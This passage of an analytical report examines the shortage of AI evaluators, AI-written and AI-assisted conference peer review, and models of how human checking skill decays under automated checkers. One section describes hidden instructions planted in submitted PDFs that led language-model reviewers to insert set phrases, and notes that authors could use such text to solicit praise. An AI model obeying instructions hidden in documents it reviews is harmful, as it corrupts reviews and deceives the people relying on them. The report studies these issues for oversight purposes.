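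Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology warns that companies tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy the law, and that assessors then find it harder to persuade them to make deeper changes. Bauer-Kahan thinks strong legal requirements can prevent testing that is only for show. Their views are compatible if the law requires an audit and also specifies what evaluators may see and whom they may question.

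### Is automation to blame?

The shortage of AI evaluators began before automation could have caused it. METR had 20 employees in March 2024, and independent evaluation of advanced AI hardly existed as a profession before then, so there was no large pool of experts for AI to shrink. Rapidly rising demand, competition from developers for the same people, and evaluators' uncertain funding and access are enough to explain the present shortage.

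Automation could still worsen the shortage if AI agents take over reading transcripts, as they largely did in the Hugging Face investigation, and new evaluators no longer learn by reading them. For AI evaluators, this part of the depletion argument remains a forecast.

Poor access could also weaken evaluators' skills. The feedback they need is often in a company's internal incident reports, which someone who leaves after six days or six weeks may never see. Better access could therefore make evaluators more skilled as well as more productive.

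Events over the next few years should help to separate the explanations.

| If the main shortage is of | Then we should see |
|---|---|
| Money | Evaluators fill their vacancies soon after their funding rises |
| Access | The same people find more serious problems once a company lets them see more |
| Institutional independence | The same people report more problems once the company no longer chooses them |
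| Skill, because of automation | New recruits do worse without AI than earlier recruits with similar experience, even where pay and access are good |

METR's recruiting difficulties count against the first explanation, at least for METR, but they could reflect either a skill shortage caused by automation or one that exists because the field is new. Britain's experience with GPT-5.5 supports the second explanation. Remarks by Saurous and by the evaluators Bauer-Kahan quotes support the third, although they describe pressure and don't show that anyone changed a finding.

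The second explanation may soon be easier to check. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow their six-week pilot with a longer assessment in early 2027, with broader access. If much the same team then finds serious gaps in tests it has already reviewed, it probably missed them the first time because its access was limited, though it might also find more simply because it has had more time.

Evaluators could start testing the fourth explanation now by giving every job applicant the same unaided transcript test, like the one in the trial proposed earlier, and recording their years of experience. Falling scores from year to year among applicants with similar experience would be an early sign of lost skill, provided the same sorts of people were still applying.

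## Is scientific review keeping up with AI?

Nobody keeps an official count of AI evaluators, but the largest AI research conferences, including NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, release figures on their paper reviewers. AI researchers publish much of their work at these conferences, so the figures give some idea of whether expert checking is keeping pace with AI research.

A reviewer reads a few papers and writes an assessment and a score for each. An area chair compares a paper's reviews, decides how much weight to give each one and recommends whether to accept the paper. Senior area chairs supervise the area chairs and help with borderline papers. The area chairs' judgement "largely determines our program", according to NeurIPS's *Refining the Review Cycle* (2026).

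### More reviewers, but not necessarily more expertise

Gan and Gan report that submissions to ICLR rose by 59.8% from 2024 to 2025. The list of reviewers more than doubled, probably because a new ICLR rule required many authors to review. The rule didn't cover area chairs. Their number grew by only 31.9%, so submissions per area chair rose from 11.6 to 14.1. NeurIPS showed a similar pattern. The table also includes 2026 figures from ICLR (2026).

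| | ICLR 2024 | ICLR 2025 | ICLR 2026 | NeurIPS 2024 | NeurIPS 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 7,262 | 11,603 | 19,525 | 15,671 | 21,575 |
| Listed reviewers | 8,950 | 18,325 | 21,674 | 13,640 | 20,518 |
| Area chairs | 624 | 823 | 1,634 | 1,393 | 1,663 |
| Submissions per listed reviewer | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.90 | 1.15 | 1.05 |
| Submissions per area chair | 11.6 | 14.1 | 11.9 | 11.2 | 13.0 |

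In 2026 ICLR nearly doubled its number of area chairs, which brought their load almost back to the 2024 level. But submissions grew by 68% and the list of reviewers by only 18%, so there were more submissions per reviewer. ICML (2026) reports 24,661 submissions that year but gives no figures for reviewers or area chairs. AAAI, another large conference, nearly tripled its committee to over 28,000 people as submissions doubled to more than 30,000.

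These counts are weak evidence of competence. ICLR requires anyone with three or more submissions to review at least six papers. This selects people for how much they write, and they may have little interest in reviewing. The list also includes people who submitted no reviews. ICLR (2026) reports that 18,054 reviewers supplied the reviews, about a sixth fewer than the number listed.

The growth in area chairs is just as hard to interpret. ICML expects its area chairs to have seniority, reviewing experience and broad knowledge of several subfields, which take years to acquire. At least 811 of ICLR's 1,634 area chairs in 2026 had not held that role at ICLR in 2025. Some had probably held it at other conferences, but the total doesn't show how many. Su and Su write in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews* that the pool of high-quality reviewers has grown much more slowly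 than submissions.

AI has probably contributed to the surge in papers, but it didn't start it. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) traces a rise from 9,467 submissions in 2020, before chatbots could help much with writing them. For its next conference, ICLR will limit submissions instead of only recruiting more reviewers. No author may submit more than 20 papers, and newcomers may submit only one. These limits reduce the number of checks needed in the coverage ratio.

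### How many reviews does AI write?

Reviewers with too many papers can hand the work to a chatbot. Pangram, which makes AI-detection software, analysed 75,800 reviews for ICLR 2026. It classed 21% as entirely AI-written and found signs of AI in more than half, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025). In a similar test of reviews from 2022, it classed nearly all as human, which suggests the software rarely mistakes purely human writing for AI. The submissions contained less AI text, and only 9% were more than half AI-generated.

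The 21% figure comes from an industry analysis that has not been peer reviewed, as *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026) points out. Another detector gives a very different figure. *Sem-Detect* (2026) compared the two detectors on the reviews of about 600 ICLR 2026 papers.

| How the detector classed the reviews | Pangram's detector | Sem-Detect |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written | 24% | 5% |
| Refined with AI | 32% | 61% |
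| Human-written | 44% | 34% |

Across all 76,139 ICLR reviews, these rates would mean either about 18,000 AI-written reviews or about 4,000. Nobody knows the true number, because there is no independent record of how people wrote them. The detectors' results agree that AI had some part in more than half of the reviews, and differ mainly on whether it wrote or polished them. That difference matters most here, because a reviewer who studied the paper and had a chatbot correct the English has still checked it, while one who pasted the paper into a chatbot and copied out the answer has not.

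ICLR's organisers ran two AI-text detectors on every review but called the accuracy of such tools "far from perfect". They told area chairs which reviews both detectors had flagged and left the chairs to judge the quality of those reviews.

ICML used a more reliable method that catches far fewer people. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers hid an instruction in each submitted PDF, telling any language model to include two phrases in its review. They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so a person would almost never use both by accident. The method exposed 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 people who had agreed not to use AI at all. ICML rejected 497 papers as a penalty.

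This 1% is a minimum. The method misses anyone who rewrote the chatbot's text or noticed the instruction, and ICML penalised only reviewers working under the no-AI rule. Other reviewers were allowed to use AI to help them understand papers and polish their reviews.

AI-written reviews also seem less discriminating. In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) analysed more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from the three conferences and found that reviews written with AI help were more lenient towards weak papers. When the researchers had AI write whole reviews, the scores bunched together so much that they did little to separate good papers from bad ones.

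### The AAAI trial

In 2025, AAAI gave each of the 22,977 papers in full review one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones. This was a better test of what AI can do than cases where reviewers secretly use chatbots. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues built the system and describe it in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026). It examined each paper in five stages, could run code and search the literature, and then criticised and revised its own draft. It finished all the reviews in less than a day and cost under $1 per paper.

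In a survey with 5,834 responses, people rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria. On a scale from −2 to 2, the AI reviews scored 0.67 points higher for identifying technical errors. People rated them worse for overemphasising minor issues, making technical errors of their own and giving unhelpful suggestions.

Among committee members who rated an AI review, 47% said it had found problems that a human would have struggled to catch, and 49% said it had missed points that a human would probably have caught. Only 14% said it had changed their view of the paper. The most common complaint in written comments was that the AI reviews judged a paper's novelty and importance poorly. Participation was voluntary and everyone knew which reviews came from AI, so enthusiasts or opponents may have skewed the results.

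Biswas and colleagues also tested the system on 783 errors that a language model had planted in published papers. The system caught 64% of them, compared with 43% for a single simple prompt. It caught 76% of errors about the work's correctness but only 45% of those about its significance. In some cases an early stage found a significance error but the final review left it out.

These figures may overstate how well the system performs, because an AI planted the errors and another AI judged whether the reviews had caught them. No human reviewers took the same test, so it can't show whether the AI would have done better than they would. The trial also can't show how often AI and human decisions agree, because the AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations.

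In other trials, people still write the reviews. ICLR tested giving reviewers AI feedback in 2025. NeurIPS's *AI reviewing experiment* compares reviewers who use a language model freely with those given structured guidance on using it. Area chairs assess the reviews without knowing which group they came from. This removes the labelling problem in the AAAI survey, but area chairs may still prefer a well-written review to one that finds a fatal error.

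AI reviewers are also open to manipulation. In ICML's tests, most models followed hidden instructions more than 80% of the time. ICML used such instructions to catch rule-breakers, but an author could use them to ask for praise. Conferences can scan papers for hidden text, but some respondents to the AAAI survey feared that authors would write in whatever style AI reviewers favour, which would be harder to stop.

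Authors can now also get AI feedback before they submit. ICLR has offered them a Google tool that other conferences had already tried. This should remove many errors before review, but the tool and the conference's AI reviewer would both miss errors in any blind spots they share.

### How consistent was human review before AI?

In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS measured the consistency of its reviewing by having two separate committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of accept-or-reject decisions, according to the summary in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The conference would have rejected about half of the papers it accepted if it had repeated the process.

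An example shows how these two numbers are related. Suppose each committee accepts 250 of 1,000 papers. If they disagree on 250 decisions, each has accepted 125 papers that the other rejected, and only 125 papers were accepted by both. Two committees choosing at random would both accept about 62 of the same papers. So human reviewers did much better than a lottery, but luck still determined whether many papers were accepted.

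Both experiments took place before ChatGPT, so neither AI-written reviews nor the recent surge in submissions can explain the result. But they measured agreement rather than accuracy. Two committees may disagree because they value different kinds of research, or agree because both missed the same error.

### Experts grade two papers by AI agents

Kirgis and colleagues wanted reviewers who knew the subject unusually well, so they had researchers grade AI agents' papers on questions from the researchers' own work. They took the central questions from two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026 but not yet public, one about the personas that language models adopt and the other about detecting when new data differ from what a model expects. They gave each question to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use and web access. The researchers who wrote the original papers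 then graded the results.

The agents did nearly all the engineering themselves, including repairing faulty computer set-ups and running hundreds of experiments. But the original authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They found the experiments poorly chosen, the conclusions unsupported and the writing very hard to follow.

An AI reviewer that saw only the finished papers raised many of the same objections.

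| What the original authors objected to | What the AI reviewer wrote |
|---|---|
| The personas paper tested traits that looked hand-picked | The traits were "the friendliest possible case" |
| The personas paper used a weak and possibly circular measure | It was unclear whether the measure captured wordiness or topic |
| The data paper tried a few signals and concluded that none could work | Failure of six hand-designed statistics doesn't rule out an advantage |
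| The data paper largely repeated earlier research | The result "largely confirms an existing prior" |

A careful reader without the original authors' knowledge could therefore probably have noticed most of these faults, but some would have been harder to see. Viet Nguyen, who graded the data paper, could name the earlier studies it repeated, but a reviewer from another subfield might have thought the work was new.

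The bigger difference was in how much weight the AI reviewer and the experts gave the faults. The AI reviewer listed the fatal ones among many minor complaints and usually concluded "weak reject", while the experts saw no case for acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats, although they needed to start again. A separate AI reviewing tool even recommended accepting early drafts. A hurried human reviewer might have been as lenient. In 2025, blind reviewers for an ICLR workshop scored one of three AI-written papers from an earlier system above the acceptance threshold.

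Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in the study. The original authors knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. The study covered only two papers, although a second run on one question with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar faults. Because both papers were bad, the AI reviewer's rejections don't show that it can recognise a good one. Someone could test this by mixing the agents' papers with human papers of varying quality and sending them to human and AI reviewers who aren't told who wrote each one.

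The result fits the main complaint in the AAAI survey, that AI reviewers find many faults but are poor at judging which ones matter. Judging which faults matter is largely the area chair's job. AI reviews might therefore reduce reviewers' work while giving area chairs more to read, and area chairs need the experience that takes longest to build.

### Is review failing, or was it always noisy?

Review may be failing because there are too few experts. Conferences have filled their reviewer lists with people who are required to review, and some of them have a chatbot do it. *AI's latest casualty* (2026) argues that peer review breaks down when nobody can trace a judgement to the person responsible for it. Sharma and colleagues found lenient scores, as we would expect if many reviewers were handing their reviews to chatbots.

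The other interpretation is that review was always unreliable and AI is improving it. The NeurIPS experiments show that experts often disagreed even when conferences were smaller, and the AAAI trial suggests that AI finds technical errors people overlook. A tired reviewer with six papers may do better if AI provides a list of possible faults.

The evidence so far doesn't rule out either reading, and both could be partly right. AI may be improving the detection of technical errors while a shortage of experts makes judgements of importance worse. To find out, a conference could repeat the two-committee experiment with current reviewers and include papers with known errors, some that researchers found after publication and some that human experts planted.

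| Comparison | If review is failing for want of experts | If it was always noisy and AI improves it |
|---|---|---|
| Two committees from the current pool, judging the same papers | They disagree more often than in 2014 and 2021 | They disagree about as often as before |
| Proven specialists and the current pool, both without AI | The specialists catch many more serious errors | There is little difference |
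| The current pool with and without AI | AI does little to close the gap with the specialists | Reviewers with AI catch many more serious errors, with few extra false alarms |

The experiment has to count the errors each group catches, because two committees that received the same AI review would probably agree more often even if the review was wrong.

The two-committee part would require relatively few extra reviews. If the earlier rate of disagreement was exactly 25%, the conference would need about 600 papers for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 30%. At four reviews per paper, the second committee would add 2,400 reviews, or about 3% of the number that ICLR handled in 2026. Finding enough proven specialists for the second comparison would be harder, and the organisers' failure to find them would be evidence of a shortage.

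## Can human checking skill be maintained on purpose?

Airlines and nuclear power stations make their staff practise skills they seldom need. An organisation that relies on AI to check work could do the same, although practising without the AI is slower than working with it. Gan and Gan's model calculates how much skill such an organisation would choose to keep, and how much it would need if its AI checker failed.

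### Three sources of evidence

The model covers one kind of error at a time, such as a security hole in a proposed change to a program. Reviewers have baseline evidence that anyone could use without special training, such as the result of a simple test. Their own skill and an automated checker both add to that evidence.

Gan and Gan measure how well all this works with d′ ("d-prime"), which psychologists use to describe how well someone can tell two kinds of case apart:

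d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of errors reviewers catch, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound work they wrongly flag. The function z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(5%) is −1.645. Reviewers who catch half the errors and wrongly flag 5% of sound work have a d′ of 0 − (−1.645) = 1.645. The formula includes false alarms because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every error.

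If the sources of evidence are independent, their contributions to the square of d′ add up:

d′² = baseline evidence + human skill + automated checker

For the reviewers above, d′² is about 2.71. In Gan and Gan's illustration, 0.25 of this is baseline evidence and 2.46 is skill. An automated checker that adds 6.25 raises the total to 8.96, which makes d′ about 2.99. At the same 5% false-alarm rate, the reviewers and the checker together catch 91.1% of errors.

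Evidence has diminishing returns in this model. The next table shows the effect of raising skill from 2 to 3 with the same baseline and false-alarm rate.

| Automated checker | Errors caught with skill of 2 | Errors caught with skill of 3 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or not working | 44.2% | 56.3% | 12 points |
| Weak (2.25) | 68.3% | 75.8% | 7.5 points |
| Strong (16) | 99.6% | 99.7% | 0.1 points |

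Extra human skill adds almost nothing while the strong checker is working, because there are hardly any errors left to catch, but it is very valuable when the checker fails. An organisation that weighs both situations will therefore keep less skill if it has a better checker, unless failures are very common or very damaging.

### What happens when the checker fails

Gan and Gan simulated three organisations that differ only in the quality of their checker. Each organisation loses 15% of its reviewers' skill every period and can replace it by paying for routine practice or formal training. It chooses the amounts of each that minimise the total of this spending and the harm from missed errors. The managers foresee the loss of skill and bear all the harm themselves, so the result doesn't depend on carelessness or on passing the harm to others.

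| Automated checker | Routine practice kept | Errors caught while it works | When it first fails | Five periods later | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Medium | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Strong | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

These results come from simulations with illustrative settings, and nobody has measured such failure rates in a real organisation. The 21.5% applies after the checker has worked for a long time, which is the worst case. People with no training for the task would catch 12.6%, so the reviewers with the strong checker have lost most of their expertise. They recover fairly quickly because the organisation starts rebuilding their skill at once and new training takes effect in the next period.

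Choosing the strong checker is still sensible on average. If both organisations start with equally skilled staff, the one with the strong checker has an expected cost about 62% lower. Over a long simulated history, it misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the organisation with the weak checker. During failures, however, it misses 41.3% of errors, compared with 23.0% for the other organisation.

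These averages assume that errors are no more common when the checker is down. That may be wrong, since a major change to a system could disable the checker and introduce new errors at the same time. They also assume that the checker is down 20% of the time. This would be a lot for ordinary outages, but a checker also counts as down when the work shifts to cases it can't handle. If failures were rarer, the organisation would have less reason to maintain its checking skill, and its reviewers would be even less prepared for the first failure.

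The length of each outage matters as well as the total downtime. A checker that is down 20% of the time could have many short outages or a few long ones. If outages are long, the organisation has more reason to rebuild skill once one has begun and less reason to maintain it beforehand. Average uptime therefore doesn't show how ready the reviewers are.

Formal training is also a poor guide to how well reviewers can catch errors on their own. All three organisations in the simulation keep some training, because the first hours of it are cheaper than practice. The organisation with the strong checker could truthfully tell a regulator that it trains its reviewers, even though they would catch only about a fifth of errors on their own.

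### When better tools make skill more valuable

Some tools help only people who already know the subject. A warning about a doubtful step in a proof, for example, is of little use to someone who can't follow the proof. In such cases, the skill and the tool make each other more useful, so an organisation with a better tool would have reason to keep more skill.

The additive formula leaves out this kind of complementarity because it gives every reviewer the same benefit from the checker. Gan and Gan suggest testing this assumption by measuring people with and without the checker. If the checker adds more to the d′² of people who do well unaided, Gan and Gan's result may not hold. The result may also fail if the reviewers and the checker share blind spots, because their evidence would then overlap and the sum would overstate what they can catch.

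Even with the additive formula, skill and tools can be complements when an organisation tolerates very few false alarms and catches few errors. Suppose it allows a false alarm rate of only 1%. Without a checker, raising skill from 0 to 1 increases the share of errors caught from 3.4% to 11.3%, a gain of 8 percentage points. With a very weak checker worth 1, the same improvement raises the share from 11.3% to 20.4%, a gain of 9 points. Each small piece of evidence makes the next more useful because no single piece is enough to justify an alarm.

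This exception probably doesn't matter much for the best AI checkers. It disappears when the false-alarm limit is above about 2.3%. Under stricter limits, a better checker still reduces investment in skill if the old one could catch at least half the errors with only baseline evidence. The first kind of complementarity, where the tool needs an expert to interpret it, is a more serious challenge to the model. The FrontierMath review may be an example, if it took specialists to confirm the AI's flags.

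### How much skill to hold in reserve

An organisation might plan to retrain its reviewers only after the checker fails. Gan and Gan show why this doesn't protect the first decisions. Suppose that the reviewers need a skill of 1 to catch enough errors, that they lose 10% of their skill each period, and that training takes four periods to have any effect. If they start with exactly 1, their skill over the first four decisions is 1, 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729, so they fall short on three of the four. To have 1 left at the fourth decision, they must start with

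1 ÷ 0.9³ = 1.372.

The organisation therefore needs 37% more skill than the task requires. The general formula is

starting skill = required skill ÷ (share that survives each period)^(periods until training counts − 1).

The result is very sensitive to how fast skill fades and how long training takes.

| Skill lost each period | Training counts after 2 periods | After 4 periods | After 8 periods |
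|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 | 1.17 | 1.43 |
| 10% | 1.11 | 1.37 | 2.09 |
| 20% | 1.25 | 1.95 | 4.77 |

A reserve looks affordable for the cases in the top left of the table and unrealistic for those in the bottom right. For work that takes years to learn, an organisation would do better to slow the loss of skill than to build a reserve.

The organisation could also keep a steady flow of trainees. In the 10% example, if trainees who started earlier add 0.1 each period, they exactly replace what the others lose, and a starting skill of 1 is enough. The required starting skill also falls if reviewers regain skill by working without the checker during the failure, or if the organisation can quickly hire people who are already skilled.

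The required skill may be far above what an organisation would otherwise keep. To catch 90% of errors without a checker, at 5% false alarms, reviewers need a skill of 8.31, while the simulated organisation with the medium checker has 2.46. These calculations also cover only how well people detect errors, not how long reviewing takes. If the checker used to read everything, its failure would leave reviewers with far more to read.

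### Practice rules in nuclear power and aviation

A practice floor is a rule requiring people to do a minimum amount of unaided work to keep a licence or role. Nuclear power and aviation have the closest existing examples.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Operators' Licenses* (1987) requires American power reactor operators to work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter, which is 56 to 60 hours, or a little over a tenth of full-time work. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours under the direction of a licensed operator before returning to the job.

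Hours on shift are a weak guarantee of skill, though, because an operator could spend all of them watching a plant run normally, which is the situation Bainbridge worried about. The rules on training and testing address this better. Operators must pass a practical test every year and a written examination during each training programme, which lasts at most two years. In the standard programme, they practise events such as a loss of coolant or electrical power every year, and a fault in an automatic control system every two years. They can practise on a simulator if the event doesn't occur at the plant. The regulator may approve a different programme based on an analysis of the job.

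The Code of Federal Regulations' *Pilot qualification* rule requires airline pilots to have made three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the previous 90 days, in the air or in an approved simulator. A pilot who misses the deadline must make three more under supervision, including a take-off with a simulated engine failure. But the rule contains nothing about automation, so it doesn't set a minimum amount of flying by hand.

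In January 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airlines, encouraged them to give pilots more manual flying. *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), an audit by the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General, found that the FAA had no way to tell how often pilots flew manually. Senior officials estimated that pilots used automation 90% of the time, but had no industry-wide analysis to support the figure. The auditors visited nine randomly selected airlines, and only two had analysed how much their pilots used autopilot. Two of the nine discouraged manual flying in normal conditions. One of these allowed it mainly in "low-threat" environments, where its managers said its pilots rarely, if ever, flew.

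Pilots' own accounts could not reliably replace records. The auditors describe a 2010 study of 30 experienced airline pilots, 80% of whom said they usually flew by hand below 10,000 feet. Flying with only basic instruments, they averaged between 2.4 and 3.2 out of 5 on different manoeuvres, below the FAA's standard of 4. These pilots had presumably met the 90-day rule, so the study suggests that its three take-offs and landings are not enough to maintain every manual skill.

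Tests can miss a loss of skill if candidates are allowed to use the automation. One pilot who conducted official evaluations told the auditors that most candidates turned on the autopilot as soon as they could, to avoid making a mistake. A competence test for people who evaluate AI could miss the same loss if they took it with an AI assistant switched on.

Since March 2019 American airlines have had to give pilots simulator training in manual arrivals and departures, and in responding to unreliable speed readings. In 2016 the Office of Inspector General objected that the FAA hadn't shown this training would be enough to maintain manual skills. Inspector General Scovel (2019), in *Perspectives on Overseeing the Safety of the U.S. Air Transportation System*, told a Senate subcommittee that the FAA had since taken steps to emphasise manual flying, as his office had recommended.

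Simulation lets people practise handling rare and dangerous events, but it has limits. Scovel noted that existing simulators didn't fully reproduce the Boeing 737 MAX, which had recently had two fatal accidents, and that no American airline yet had a simulator for it. A 2013 NASA study cited by the auditors found that airlines often rehearsed emergencies in a predictable form, and that pilots' responses to these might not carry over to surprises in real flight. Similarly, AI evaluators who practise on last year's transcripts could be unprepared for a new model that misbehaves in a new way.

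None of this shows how much error these rules prevent, because every operator or pilot has to follow them, so there is no obvious comparison group. An organisation that introduces an AI checker could test whether practice maintains skill by randomly assigning some teams to do a minimum amount of unaided work. If unaided scores fell in the other teams but not in the practising teams, the practice would be working. Gan and Gan propose a similar trial of training.

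### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and overseers must be able to stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

According to Gan and Gan, the Act doesn't specify how people should maintain this competence when AI does the routine work, or how to verify that they could manage without an automated component. The older industries differ in this respect.

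| | Reactor operators | Airline pilots | People who oversee high-risk AI in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum practice | Seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts a quarter | Three take-offs and landings in 90 days | Not specified |
| Regular tests | Practical test every year, plus a written examination | Yes, under other rules | Not specified |
| Return after too little practice | 40 supervised hours | Three supervised take-offs and landings | Not specified |
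| Practice for when automation fails | Control-system faults every two years | Manual arrivals and departures in a simulator | Not specified |

The Act covers many kinds of work, so a single number of hours would make little sense. Overseeing AI that screens job applicants takes different skills from overseeing AI that reads hospital scans, and those skills may fade at different speeds. Regulators could still ask each organisation which errors its overseers must be able to catch, how many they catch without AI, and when they were last tested.

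Gan and Gan suggest borrowing three elements from the reactor rules: a minimum amount of unaided checking, a regular unaided test on cases with known answers, and supervised work for anyone who falls below the minimum. They would base the minimum on how many errors people need to catch rather than on a set number of hours. This seems right, since a reviewer who passes the test after two hours of practice a month gains little from being required to do ten.

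A minimum practice requirement would be harder to enforce for AI evaluators than for reactor operators. A supervisor can see who is in a control room, but someone who works on a laptop can consult a chatbot unnoticed. ICML caught hundreds of reviewers breaking its no-AI rule, and probably missed others. Regulators would probably learn more from a supervised test than from a log of practice hours.

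Awareness of automation bias may not help much either. Gan and Gan cite a 2010 review, which found that the bias affects experts too and that neither training nor instructions had prevented it. An organisation could therefore satisfy the wording on awareness with a short course and still have reviewers who accept wrong answers.

### Planting errors to test the reviewers

An organisation can measure its reviewers' skill by planting errors in work that it has otherwise verified and counting how many they catch. Trainers test reactor operators in a similar way by simulating faults.

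Suppose a reviewer's work includes 20 planted errors over three months, and the organisation retrains anyone who catches 13 or fewer. A reviewer who has slipped from catching 80% of errors to catching 60% would fail this test 75% of the time. A reviewer who still catches 80% would fail about 9% of the time. So 20 errors are enough to detect many serious declines, but too few to justify dismissing someone for a single bad result. A manager who only wants to offer practice can accept more false alarms.

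Smaller declines are much harder to detect. In the simulation, reviewers with the medium checker would lose 0.37 units of skill, measured as d′², in one period without practice or training. A test with 100 faulty cases and 100 sound ones measures d′² with a standard error of about 0.8, more than twice that loss. To measure how fast skill fades, researchers would need longer intervals, more cases or results from many reviewers. The same test would easily show whether reviewers were anywhere near the level needed to catch 90% of errors unaided.

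Planted errors can also reveal whether people use the AI well. In the medium case, the reviewers alone catch 50% of errors and the checker alone catches about 80%, both at 5% false alarms. If their evidence is independent and they combine it properly, they should catch 91% together. Suppose they catch only 84%. They are still doing better than the checker alone, so an ordinary comparison might look satisfactory, but over half of the possible improvement is missing. Either the reviewers and the checker share blind spots, or the reviewers are deferring to the checker when they should overrule it. (The 91% assumes that the checker reports how suspicious each case is. If it only reports pass or fail, the reviewers have less to work with and some shortfall is unavoidable.)

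If the organisation regularly tests the automated checker on new cases from current work, it can also catch a decline that would otherwise go unnoticed. This matters because nobody will turn to the human reserve if they think the machine still works.

Results from planted errors apply only to the kinds of error that someone thought to plant. An evaluator who finds every planted case of cheating might still miss a new kind of deception. The organisation also has to track its planted errors and remove any that reviewers miss, because an error left in place could cause an accident.

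Reviewers may object to the tests for good reasons. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the results for performance reviews. If managers rewarded the number of planted errors caught, reviewers might also learn to recognise planted errors and pay less attention to everything else. These problems would be smaller if someone other than the line manager ran the tests and a poor result led to practice or rest rather than punishment.

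### Changing how people work with AI

Mitchell and colleagues list many ways to help people who oversee AI agents. The table groups some of them by the problem they address.

| Problem | Suggested measures |
|---|---|
| Loss of skill | Regular work without AI; moving people between assisted and unassisted versions of a task; retraining |
| Deference to the AI | Having reviewers record their own view before seeing the AI's; letting them choose when to see it; asking what evidence would change their mind |
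| Fatigue | Compulsory breaks; sharing long tasks between people; presenting related actions together for a single review; leaving checks that need no judgement to machines |
| Pressure to approve | Keeping reviewers separate from people who benefit from approval; dropping targets for the amount of work approved |

Most of these measures help people use the skill they have, and only those in the first row are mainly intended to preserve it. Recording a view before seeing the AI's answer probably does both, since people may learn more when they work out their own answer first. It also leaves a record of how often the reviewer and the AI disagree and which was right. The reviewer loses the time that AI would have saved, but an organisation could limit that loss by requiring this step for a random tenth of cases, which would also give a fair sample of how people perform unaided.

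Some warning signs can be seen without extra tests. A reviewer may have stopped reading carefully if they spend less and less time on each case but approve the same proportion, or if they take no longer over complicated cases than simple ones. But faster reviews can also mean the reviewer has become more efficient. Checking whether the reviewer catches planted errors would show which is true.

Mitchell and colleagues drew most of the list from earlier research on automation, psychology and computer interfaces, and added a few ideas of their own. They recommend combining several measures but have not tested the combination. They note early evidence that people may dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance. A company that sells AI agents therefore has a commercial reason not to design them this way, even if its customers' employers would benefit.

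### What it would cost, and who would pay

Regular practice without AI may reduce output less than expected. Suppose a reviewer checks 20 items a day with AI and 5 without it. If the reviewer works unaided one day in ten, the average falls from 20 to 18.5 items a day, a loss of 7.5%. The loss would be larger if AI made the reviewer 50 times faster and the employer wanted most of the work done unaided. It is unknown whether one day in ten is enough to maintain the skill.

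Gan and Gan calculate the cost of a different kind of rule, which requires an organisation to always keep enough human skill to catch at least half of all errors if its checker fails. In their simulation, organisations with weak or medium checkers would keep that much skill anyway, so the rule costs them nothing. It raises the expected cost of the organisation with the strong checker by about 15%. On these numbers, that organisation could use better AI, keep a reasonable reserve of human skill, and still pay about a third less than one with a medium checker.

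An organisation may still refuse to pay to maintain checking skill if other people suffer most of the harm. When the simulated organisation with the medium checker bears only 30% of the harm from missed errors, it keeps less than a quarter as much skill, and its reviewers catch 23% of errors instead of 50% when the checker fails. Legal liability could correct this by making the organisation pay for more of the damage. But liability alone won't guarantee that reviewers meet a fixed standard during rare failures, because even an organisation that bears all the harm gives such failures little weight and may keep too little skill.

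In nuclear power, each company that runs a plant also runs and pays for its training programme. A rule that applies to every company removes the advantage one could gain by cutting practice. A similar rule could work for hospitals and for companies that use AI to review code. It is less clear who would pay for practice by independent AI evaluators, whose income is uncertain, or by conference reviewers, most of whom are unpaid. Funders could include practice time in each grant to an evaluation group, but a conference would have to ask volunteers to do slower work.

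### Alternatives to a large human reserve

Less skilled reviewers can catch more errors if they accept more false alarms. If the organisation with the strong checker accepts a false-alarm rate of 20% during a failure instead of 5%, its reviewers catch 50.6% of errors at first instead of 21.5%, but they also wrongly hold up 200 of every 1,000 sound pieces of work instead of 50. This may be a good temporary measure when delays do little harm, but the organisation needs enough people to sort through the extra alarms.

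Another option is to have a second automated checker ready. This works only if the second checker doesn't fail for the same reason as the first, and the research on correlated errors suggests that a similar AI model would be a poor choice.

An organisation could also plan to bring in outside experts. That might work for a fault at one hospital or software company. But if many organisations rely on the same AI model and it fails for all of them, they will all need the same experts at the same time. A pool that looks large enough for any one organisation could then be far too small.

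Delaying the decision or suspending the service avoids the need for unaided checking, and Gan and Gan note that the human reserve can then be small or zero. How far this helps depends on the work. A scientific conference could postpone its decisions for a month without endangering anyone, but a hospital can't postpone an urgent brain scan, so its radiologists have to be able to read one unaided. An AI company can usually delay releasing a new model, though it may be reluctant if a competitor is about to release one. Withdrawing a model that customers already depend on is harder and could itself do harm.

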